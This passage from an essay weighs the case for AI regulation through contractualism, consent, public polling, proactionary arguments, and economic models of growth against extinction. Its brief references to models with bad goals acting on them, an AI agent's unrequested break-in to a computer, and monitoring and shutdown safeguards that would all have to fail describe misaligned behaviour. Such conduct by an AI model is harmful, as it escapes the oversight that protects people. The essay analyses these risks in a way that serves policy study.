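Judging risks ex post can bring back paralysis. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to a piece of a passing aircraft. If ten million people like him each face a one-in-a-million risk of this injury, somebody will almost certainly be injured. That person's complaint is much stronger than a passenger's complaint about having to take the train, so air travel would have to stop. So would making toast, since one of hundreds of millions of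 toasters will eventually start a fatal fire. Both are allowed ex ante because each person's risk is tiny. Endörfer replies that ex post contractualism need not be so strict if victims receive proper compensation. He argues that the ex ante view is callous because it can't explain why the farmer should receive the full value of his arm rather than a millionth of it.

Endörfer applies the strict ex post test only to harms that are almost certain to happen to somebody, and suggests that contractualists may discount less likely ones. A 2% risk of extinction from AI wouldn't meet that condition, so the ex post view could, oddly, be stricter about falling aircraft parts than about a substantial chance of killing everyone. The view is better suited to smaller harms from AI, because if hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot, its advice will almost certainly do serious harm to some of them.

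Under the ex ante view, each person could weigh a model's benefits against their own chance of death. But a patient with a terminal illness may gain from taking the risk, while a healthy child may have much more to lose. A contractualist has to answer whoever has the strongest complaint, so showing that the average person would benefit isn't enough.

Rüger also objects that ex ante contractualism makes ignorance too important. In his example, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you must choose between letting him kill the one in the weakest box and letting him slightly disfigure the other 25. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque and anyone could be in the weakest one, each hostage has better prospects if you allow the killing. If a disfigured person's life is rated 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's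 expected value is about 9.62 with the killing and 9.52 with the disfigurement. It is hard to believe that painting the boxes could make the killing permissible. Ex ante contractualism would also give an AI company a reason not to find out which people its model endangers.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only for objective chance, not for ignorance. That would help with Zeta, but a regulator can't measure the objective chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe. In *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011), the legal scholar Barbara Fried argues more generally that any workable rule for everyday risks must let small benefits to many people justify a chance of serious harm to one, the trade-off contractualists wanted to avoid.

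### Improbable harm and abnormal harm

Smith thinks these problems arise because philosophers measure risk only by probability. He distinguishes a harm that is *improbable* from one that is *abnormal*, meaning that it would need a special explanation. Any set of winning lottery numbers is improbable, but nobody asks what went wrong when those numbers come up. If someone plays Russian roulette with 100,000 revolvers and the victim dies, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in one of them. But if a neighbour dies because someone made toast, people will ask whether there was faulty wiring or a gas leak, and why nobody put out the fire.

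Smith thinks we have a right that other people not expose us to harms that would be too normal a result of their actions. Roulette infringes this right however many revolvers there are, and making toast doesn't. The player's intention doesn't matter either. McCarthy had suggested that roulette is worse because the player means to impose a risk, but Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who plays only because somebody has offered him toast, and who behaves hardly any better than a player who does mean to impose a risk.

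Smith doesn't discuss AI, but his distinction applies to it even when the probability of harm is unknown. If a company can't tell what goals its training has produced, and nothing would stop a model with bad goals from acting on them, a disaster would need little special explanation. The company would be relying on luck, like the roulette player. If the company contains the model, monitors it and can shut it down, a disaster would require several safeguards to fail, and investigators would ask how each one failed. A company therefore has good reason to add safeguards even if nobody can say how much they lower the probability of disaster. The break-ins of 2026 also make it harder to call an AI agent's unrequested attack on a computer abnormal.

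But the view has awkward consequences. Suppose the river in the chemical example has a high fence and signs against trespassing. Anyone who reached the water would have done something unusual, so dumping the chemical might infringe nobody's rights, even if so many people lived downstream that the chance of hurting at least one was still 63%. Smith accepts that probability may matter for other reasons. The scale of the harm must matter too, because a disaster that needs an unusual explanation is still worth preventing if it could kill everyone. People will also disagree about what is normal. A sceptic would say that the end of humanity needs a lot of explaining, even if a break-in doesn't.

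### Who could consent

Doctors usually avoid these puzzles by telling patients the risks of an operation and letting them refuse. AI developers can't do the same for everyone their models might affect. Even if only one person in a million refused, a release would face 8,000 vetoes. Hansson points out that vetoes over ordinary risks would create "a society of stalemates", in which people could stop each other from driving or lighting coal fires. Any weaker arrangement exposes some people to risks they have no right to refuse, and he doesn't think that should be called *informed consent*. People would also struggle to give informed consent to a risk that experts can't estimate.

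Häggström agrees that the medical model doesn't fit, and compares AI with schemes to engineer the world's climate, which would also affect nearly everyone. But he thinks companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" before going ahead. That would require elections in which the danger from AI was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

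An election of that kind would be a big improvement on a decision by a company's board, but many of the people at risk still wouldn't have consented. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population and can't consent for the rest, so the most dangerous systems would need agreement between countries. Children and people who haven't been born can't vote. The losing side in an election hasn't consented in the way a patient does, so the majority still owes it a fair share of the benefits and protection from the worst risks.

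Voters also need to be able to reverse a decision. Germany's parliament allowed nuclear reactors over many people's objections, but later governments reversed the policy, and the last reactors closed in 2023. A later government could not undo the publication of a dangerous model's weights or an extinction.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

One prominent proposal makes public support a condition of going ahead. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses every human at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could do this safely and keep control, and until the idea had "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for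 AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Trump ally Steve Bannon among the early supporters, and the statement has since collected more than 71,000 signatures.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the press release, in which Stuart Russell describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. This understates the proposal, which uses the word "prohibition" and sets a scientific condition that nobody can yet meet. The public condition also goes beyond safety. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the ban would continue until the public wanted superintelligence. People might reasonably refuse a perfectly controllable superintelligence because it would take their jobs or put too much power in a few hands.

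thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, who signed the statement, reports the main objections. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, doubts that research could continue in practice under a rule of "until proven safe", and thinks that enforcing it would require a global body with dangerous powers. He says he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "never". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a petition, but a law would need the definitions. It would have to say how many scientists make a consensus, which countries' publics count, and whether 55% support is "strong".

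A reader of thezvi's article asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Probably few did at the start. People accepted most of them gradually, after seeing neighbours use them, and could still change course if one turned out badly. The signatories fear that people could not do this with superintelligence.

### What the polls asked

The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside the statement. It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, according to its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Hardin's release says that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. An analysis of the same survey, published by the institute (2025), describes just under two-thirds as supporting "an immediate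 pause on development until safety is proven". These opinions differ slightly, because someone could want companies to stop before superintelligence without wanting them to stop today.

Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the 95% includes anyone who was undecided, so the 64% is a much better measure of support for waiting.

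A ban looks less popular in a poll with different options. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely American voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters want safe deployment rather than a ban or a free-for-all. This doesn't contradict the earlier poll, since someone could prefer standards to a ban and also want the standards to require proof of safety. Few respondents had probably considered what should happen if nobody could meet the standards.

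Both organisations campaign for AI safety, but other pollsters have found similar worries. A Gallup survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants America to stay ahead in AI, found that 80% of American adults would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% would put speed first. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Neither question mentioned proof of safety, so these results show a wish for caution rather than support for a particular rule.

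Respondents could not give or withhold consent through these polls. A patient can stop an operation by refusing it, but no company had to change its plans because of what 2,000 people told a pollster. The respondents didn't have to learn about the subject before answering, and nobody outside the United States took part. Even if 64% had wanted superintelligence built immediately, the other 36% would not have agreed to the risk. The polls do make it hard for a developer to claim that Americans have silently agreed to a race. Using a chatbot doesn't amount to agreement either, because a customer who accepts the terms of service can't accept a risk on behalf of other people.

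## What is lost by refusing or delaying permission

If a regulator refuses an AI system, the people it would have helped don't consent to the refusal either. Somebody with an incurable disease may die a year before a cure arrives, and neither the patient nor the regulator will know that earlier approval could have saved the patient.

### The case for letting people try

Max More proposed a rival to the precautionary principle in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). More is a philosopher in the transhumanist movement, whose members hope to overcome ageing and other human limits through technology. His principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology and requires them to count the opportunities that the restriction would destroy. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) defends a similar default for public policy, "innovation allowed". Thierer argues that officials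 should deal with problems as they appear, unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm.

The argument assumes that nobody can foresee most of a technology's benefits. When Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960, his assistant joked that it was a solution looking for a problem. Surgeons now use lasers to repair eyes, and telephone companies use them to send data through glass fibre. If Maiman had needed to prove in advance that the benefits of lasers would exceed the risks, he could have named very few of the benefits.

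Another premise is that people learn what a technology does mainly by using it, and can usually correct their mistakes. According to More, a society that halts a technology also loses the chance to learn from it. Thierer adds that people adapt well, through new habits and technical fixes that no official would have planned.

Finally, the people whom delay harms are hard to identify. Thierer quotes the congressman Jim Cooper: "The future has no lobbyists." If a new drug kills a patient, the family and the newspapers know whom to blame, but if a patient dies because a good drug is still waiting for approval, the disease is recorded as the cause. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to refuse too often.

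This last point seems right and is a good reason to distrust a regulator's instinct for caution. The point about foresight is weaker, because nobody can foresee all the harms either. The engineer Thomas Midgley helped invent leaded petrol, which poisoned people for decades. He also helped invent CFCs, refrigerant gases that replaced more toxic ones but turned out to damage the ozone layer.

More lists X-rays among the inventions that strict precaution would have prevented. Doctors saw their value within weeks, but some early operators lost fingers, arms or their lives to radiation. X-rays have since saved far more people than they killed, so the example supports More's argument. It also shows that learning by trial and error requires enough people to survive the errors and learn from them.

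Thierer accepts this limit. He would allow precaution when harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and he says governments rightly restrict uranium and bazookas. His table of conditions also includes "highly probable". On a strict reading, that would leave a 2% chance of extinction to trial and error, which makes no sense because nobody would survive to learn from the error. Similarly, More would consider restrictions only when both the probability and the severity of harm are significant, though he gives priority to irreversible harms. The case for permission is strong for most AI products, such as a program that reads X-rays, and weakest for the systems that Bengio and Russell worry about.

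### Driverless cars

*The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, estimates how many lives could be lost by waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises the results. In one scenario, Americans can buy driverless cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars learn from experience, become about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other scenario, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which don't arrive until 2040. People adopt these cars faster, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

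Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast self-driving cars spread and improve. Early release saved more lives than waiting in every scenario over the long term, and in most scenarios over the short term.

The first cars contribute very little to this result. In 2024, 39,345 people died on American roads. If cars that were 10% safer than people had done a tenth of the driving, about 390 fewer people would have died. Early release saves so many lives in the model because having many cars on public roads makes them improve sooner.

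Neither scenario happened, and nobody sold such a car in 2020. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, ran limited fleets in chosen cities, and California required separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and carrying paying passengers. Waymo's cars have nevertheless become much safer than the ones in RAND's early scenario. In recent data, their rate of reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often.

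Waymo's own researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. Human drivers would have had fewer than one death in that distance, so those miles provide little evidence about deaths. The results do suggest that driverless cars can improve a great deal under permits granted in stages, without the mass release that RAND assumed. But during a slow rollout, human drivers still do nearly all the driving and continue to have crashes.

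RAND's comparison also assumes that the car is already known to be safer than a human driver. Kalra and Groves point out that there is no accepted way to establish this, and Kalra's earlier work showed that it could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. RAND disclosed that her husband was running a company that developed driverless vehicles. She also warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise. The car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on driverless taxis.

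Kalra thinks the right policy is probably somewhere between releasing cars that are barely better than average and waiting for perfection. The same seems right for other AI systems if each failure, like a car crash, harms only a few people and the company can withdraw the product.

### What strict rules have cost

In a classic 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman examined the effects of a 1962 law that required American companies to prove their drugs worked. Using data from before the law, he predicted that without it they would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year from 1963 to 1970, but they introduced only about 16. Peltzman concluded that patients lost more from missing or late drugs than they gained by not wasting money on useless ones.

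Critics pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not passed the same law. They reported in 1978 that new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law therefore probably explains only part of the decline.

We also learn little about how good the missing drugs were by counting them. When American officials reviewed drugs from before 1962, they found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. British patients got several beta blockers, a type of heart drug, well before Americans did, and some lived longer as a result. But one of these drugs, practolol, damaged patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it in the 1970s. The evidence indicates that the 1962 law caused a real loss, though probably a smaller one than Peltzman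 thought.

Nuclear power is a better example of lives lost, because we know what replaced it. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes fewer than 0.1. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to work out which power plants would have run if Germany had not decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap, and the researchers estimated in 2019 that the extra pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. They estimated that the benefit of a lower risk of nuclear accidents was far smaller than the harm from this pollution.

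It is harder to say how much safety rules contributed to nuclear power's decline in the United States. Regulators required expensive changes while reactors were under construction, but demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973 and interest rates rose. Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power was political, and its reactors had not failed a safety standard. But the German case shows how badly a government can go wrong if it considers only the dangers of what it refuses.

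Economists have also measured smaller losses from ordinary regulation. French companies must follow many more labour rules once they have 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below that size were less likely to patent and responded less when demand for their products grew. They estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. Almost all the loss was in minor improvements, with little effect on radical inventions. Any AI law that begins at a certain size gives companies near that size the same reason not to grow, even though labour rules are not safety standards. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of $5 billion in revenue would affect few companies this way.

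Replacing prior approval with liability can still discourage innovation. Gans (2024), an economic analysis of AI adoption, cites a study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to extend product liability. Companies that supplied plastics for implants feared lawsuits that would cost far more than they earned from those sales. Small makers of AI products could face a similar problem if suppliers of the underlying models stopped selling to risky industries.

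### Rules that helped an industry grow

Strict rules can also attract customers. In the early 1920s American pilots needed no licence, planes crashed often, and few people dared to fly. Aviation companies thought they needed safety rules and asked Congress for them, and a law of 1926 required the government to license pilots and certify aircraft. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and about 173,000 in 1929. Government mail contracts and excitement over Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight also helped, so nobody can say how much of the growth was due to the safety rules.

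Rules can also create a market for a substitute, as American emission limits did for catalytic converters. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut CFC production. The economist Eugenie Dugoua compared chemicals that could replace CFCs with similar chemicals that had other uses, and found that patents and scientific papers on the substitutes rose sharply after the agreement.

Passengers can't inspect an engine, so they are more willing to buy a ticket if the plane has a certificate they trust. Hospitals and banks that can't judge an AI model for themselves may be in the same position. But a standard that no developer can meet wouldn't provide this benefit, because customers would have no certified product to trust. Estimates from French labour law or early aviation can't settle what to do about a technology that might transform the economy or end it. Economists have built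 models of that choice instead.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from an extra year of AI is therefore 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the extra year is worth the risk. If the chance of extinction is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12%, and society should stop using AI at once.

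With the 1% risk, society should also stop eventually. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones's rule is to stop when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra wealth:

| Value of extra wealth | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
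|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling adds the same amount to wellbeing | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Wellbeing has a ceiling (risk aversion of 2) | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Wellbeing nears its ceiling sooner (risk aversion of 3) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones says that his figures for the risk are "completely made up", and the model is useful mainly because it shows how much the best policy depends on them. An increase from 1% to 2% changes that policy from forty years of AI to none, even for people who value wealth most, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

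If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth can't justify a large risk of extinction. But Jones finds that a much larger risk can be worthwhile if AI also cures diseases and extends lives, because people would then gain more life, which is what extinction would take from them. The case for speed therefore depends much more on AI's medical benefits than on the wealth it creates.

In the simple model, a society that stops using AI stays at the same standard of living forever. The only choices are to use AI or give it up, with no option to make it safer first. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to the model and later corrected a coding error that had hidden some cases in which a pause was best.

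### Adopting a dangerous technology slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have terrible uses, which would emerge at an unpredictable time. If these uses emerge, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back.

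Every year without a disaster is modest evidence that none is coming. Suppose people start out 50% sure that a technology is disastrous, and that if it is, this becomes clear at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, their belief should fall to about 27%, and after thirty to about 5%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best policy is usually to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up adoption once a disaster looks unlikely.

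A technology that improves faster may call for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that an irreversible disaster would lose far more than a short delay would.

Unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast if they pay for only part of the damage. For example, a social media company could profit from disinformation that ruins a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each industry could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

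Their result depends on two assumptions that a supporter of permission should question. The first is that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many industries use the technology. If they learn mainly from use, waiting teaches them little, and Gans finds that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially when people can reverse it. OpenAI's staff did discover new kinds of misbehaviour by using a model, but a small number of closely monitored users was enough to reveal it.

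The second is that the household in the model lives forever. It can wait ten years for a better technology and still enjoy it, but a real person of 85 probably can't.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a heart patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

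His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, they would have about 1,400. A launch with a chance *x* of killing everyone therefore increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Doubling the quality of life as well would raise it to 67%.

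These limits apply only if the choice is now or never. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the danger each year, while people go on dying. In this version, the gain from another year of research eventually falls below the loss from another year of deaths, and that is the time to launch. Some of the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are:

| Yearly fall in the danger | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
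|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the chance that AI kills everyone starts at 20% or 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula implies launching when that chance is still about 19%.

A simplification in the model makes waiting look more harmful than it is. Bostrom turns the 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of death each year. For eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year. In fact, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is only 0.8%, because most people alive today are not close to death. Suppose the danger starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. With the actual death rate, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months, which makes the case for hurrying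 much weaker. The chance of extinction at launch would then be about 6%, which is still high.

Bostrom also finds that the best delay is usually longer for people who care less about the distant future, or who wouldn't stake their present life on an even chance of doubling it. In a more detailed version of his analysis, researchers make the fastest progress on safety once they can study the finished system. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full release, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He points out that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from speed, so giving them priority would mean launching earlier.

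Olle Häggström found Bostrom's paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, though many of them care about future generations, and that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom says plainly that he leaves out future people and isn't recommending a policy. But Häggström is right that the omission matters, since extinction would also prevent every future life. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that when we count future lives, very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

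Other existential risks continue during a delay, so counting future people doesn't automatically favour waiting. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to lower the total risk only if the danger from AI is high relative to other dangers, such as engineered diseases. Suppose those other dangers add 0.1% a year and a safe superintelligence would remove them. A ten-year delay then adds about one percentage point of existential risk. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI from 10% to 5%, but not if it reduces it from 1% to 0.5%.

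### "If we do not build it, others will"

All these models have a single decision-maker, but countries and companies compete. Anthropic gave this competition as its reason for dropping its promise to pause, and American officials make the same argument about China. The argument relies on three claims: that a rival will build the system almost as soon anyway, that the rival's system would be more dangerous, and that building the system first reduces the danger.

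The first claim can be false without anyone noticing. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. A rival's speed depends partly on one's own. Each country can point to the other's progress as a reason to go faster, and a leading laboratory may help its rivals if they copy its methods or steal its model weights.

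Whether a rival's system would be more dangerous depends on the kind of danger. Which government has the system matters a great deal if the worry is that a government will use AI to oppress people or win a war, but who built it matters much less if the worry is that nobody can control it.

A numerical example shows when a treaty could work. Suppose each of two countries would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 1% if both hold back, 6% if one races and 10% if both race. A country that races alone also gains 30 from its lead, and the other loses 50. If its rival holds back, a country gets −10 on average by holding back too and −30 by racing. If its rival races, it gets −110 by holding back and −100 by racing. Each country does best by copying the other, so a treaty mainly has to assure each side that the other is complying.

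If all the chances of catastrophe are ten times smaller, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. A treaty would then need penalties as well as inspections. So governments that believe the technology is extremely dangerous should find it easier to agree than governments that think it is only somewhat dangerous.

Past treaties suggest that inspection matters. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. In 1987 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles under inspection, and they destroyed nearly 2,700. Large AI training runs need enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a germ laboratory. Bostrom suggests that inspectors could check that each side's biggest centres are idle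 during a pause. He also warns that better chips and algorithms might eventually let people build dangerous systems on ordinary computers, which no inspector could find.

Without a treaty, a country that forbids a product may simply lose the companies that make it. Thierer calls this "global innovation arbitrage". A government can still require foreign companies to meet its standards before they sell to its citizens, as the European Union does. That protects customers from a bad product but not from a dangerous system running in another country.

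A developer that is ahead can also slow down alone. Bostrom considers this the safest kind of pause in some respects, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. It would be short, because he puts the current lead at a few months. The race argument is therefore a poor objection to using a lead for safety work, but a much better objection to a long pause by one country.

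### Waiting is not the same as refusing

A two-year pause gives up much less than a permanent ban. But a patient who dies during the pause can't benefit from a cure that arrives after it, so supporters of delay shouldn't describe its losses as reversible.

At current death rates, about 124 million people, or about 1.6% of the eight billion alive, would die during a two-year pause. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them from the first day, which is a very generous assumption, the pause would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1.6 percentage points. If superintelligence would have prevented only a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of about 0.16 points would be enough. Counting future generations would lower the threshold further.

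The pause might not produce that reduction, though. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail. It could come too early, before researchers have the systems they need to study. It could exempt the military, or move the work to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ends. Governments might keep extending the pause until it became a permanent ban. A fixed end date would help with the last problem, but the law would also need to specify what happens if developers still can't show that their systems are safe by then.

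## Whether innovation is good by definition

How much we lose from a pause depends on whether the delayed products are worth having. People who use "innovation" to mean improvement assume they are, and whether that assumption is justified depends partly on how they define the word.

### Three definitions and a cluster bomb

A cluster bomb opens in the air and scatters bomblets over a wide area. Some fail to explode on landing and can kill a farmer or a child years later. More than 100 countries have joined a treaty that bans these weapons. Suppose a manufacturer designs a cluster bomb that covers twice the area, and an army buys it. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the bomb is an innovation.

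A new bomb can be an innovation under the most widely used official definition. Governments measure innovation with the *Oslo Manual*, a handbook from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Its chapter *Concepts for measuring innovation* (2018) defines an innovation as a new or improved product or process that differs significantly from what an organisation had before, and that the organisation has made available to users or put to use itself. A rival company that copied the bomb a year later would also be innovating, because the bomb would be new to that company. The chapter on businesses, *Concepts and definitions for measuring business innovation* (2018), adds that an innovation need not have any positive value for society and may cause "safety, health or environmental problems".

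The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who influenced the manual, was more interested in changes that remake an industry. He described capitalism as changing its own economic structure by "incessantly destroying the old one, incessantly creating a new one", and called this process *creative destruction*. *What Is Innovation?* (Blok, 2021) lists the five forces that Schumpeter thought were behind it: new products, new production methods, new markets, new sources of raw materials and new ways of organising a business. On this account, the bomb clearly counts if it is new to the world and drives older bombs off the market. If the army buys it alongside the old ones, Schumpeter would probably have found it too minor to be interesting. In both cases, the answer depends on what happens to arms companies, not on what happens to the people who are bombed.

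Blok thinks Schumpeter gives us good reason to doubt that innovation is good in itself, because creating something new destroys something elsewhere. Diesel locomotives, for example, ruined the makers of steam engines. This is a useful correction, though the damage can be very small. The first treatment for a disease puts hardly anyone out of business.

In *A Normative Understanding of Innovation*, Kevin Michels (2022) defines innovation as "ethical change that delivers substantial applied value to beneficiaries of a domain". A domain is any setting that somebody tries to change, such as surgery or warfare. The beneficiaries must have good reason to approve of the change, so popularity alone doesn't give it value. The value must be practical, so satellite navigation counts but the theory of relativity doesn't. The change must also be ethical towards everyone, including people who don't benefit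 from it. The new bomb may do what the army wants very well, but it would maim people who never agreed to the risk, so Michels would presumably say it isn't an innovation.

A government fighting off an invasion might reply that the bomb saves more of its citizens than it kills. The two sides would then have to settle whether using the bomb is right before they could agree on whether it is an innovation, so calling it one would add nothing to what they had already settled.

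### What each definition costs

A neutral definition like the OECD's makes innovations easier to count, but it doesn't imply that more of them would be better. If a government promised to raise the share of companies that innovate, a company that developed a better cluster bomb would count toward that goal. The OECD calls value an "implicit goal" of innovation, since people rarely spend money on changes they expect to be worthless, but it says nobody can guarantee value in advance. This goal doesn't exclude the cluster bomb, because its manufacturer also expects it to be valuable to itself and its customer.

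Bourban and Rochel (2018), in *Synergies in innovation*, accept this drawback. They keep their definition of "innovation" as ethically neutral as possible and contrast the term with "progress", which implies movement towards a desirable goal. Under this definition, people can say without contradiction that an innovation made things worse.

Under Michels's definition, "innovation is good" is true in the same way as "bachelors are unmarried", so it gives no information about any particular product. Michels compares the definition to what the philosopher Charles Stevenson called a *persuasive definition*, which changes what a word applies to while keeping the feelings people attach to it. The aim is to stop companies from taking credit for changes that merely raise their profits. Although the definition might suit a prize committee judging finished work, it doesn't suit a regulator, who has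 to decide in advance.

The most misleading arguments use both definitions at once:

1. Innovation is good.
2. A strict safety rule would stop some innovation.
3. Therefore the rule would stop something good.

The first premise is true by definition if "innovation" has Michels's meaning, and the second is obviously true if it has the OECD's neutral meaning. But the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both premises. If both use the OECD's meaning, the first premise needs evidence, because some innovations, such as cluster bombs, are harmful. If both use Michels's, the second needs evidence that the products the rule would stop are ethical and beneficial. Either way, somebody has to examine the products. The neutral definition makes this harder to forget, so it is better for arguing about what to permit.

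### How an insult became a compliment

Before the nineteenth century, few people would have described themselves as innovators. Godin (2015), in *Innovation*, traces the idea to a Greek word for introducing change into the established order, which was subversive. Early Christian writers used a related Latin word more favourably, for a return to spiritual purity, but this meaning didn't survive the Reformation.

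In 1548 King Edward VI of England issued a proclamation against people who "innovate" in church ceremonies on their own authority, and threatened them with prison. The following year his government brought in a new prayer book, with a preface that condemned "innovations and new-fangledness". Evidently changes ordered by the king were acceptable, provided they weren't called innovation. A century later King Charles banned innovation again, and the Church made bishops and schoolmasters swear oaths against it. Royalists used the word against republicans, who never applied it to themselves. In the nineteenth century "social innovator" meant a socialist who wanted to overthrow private property.

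The word gained a better reputation during that century, especially in France, as writers began to credit innovators with political and material progress. After the Second World War, governments adopted it to describe inventions that companies had brought to market and started collecting statistics on them. Godin complains that innovation has since turned from a means into an end, so that people offer it as a solution without asking what the problem is.

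In both periods, people used the word in place of an argument. Edward's officials could condemn a new ceremony by calling it an innovation, without having to show that it hurt anyone. A company that objects to a safety rule only by calling it a threat to innovation also skips the argument, but it assumes that innovation is good rather than bad.

### Pro-innovation bias

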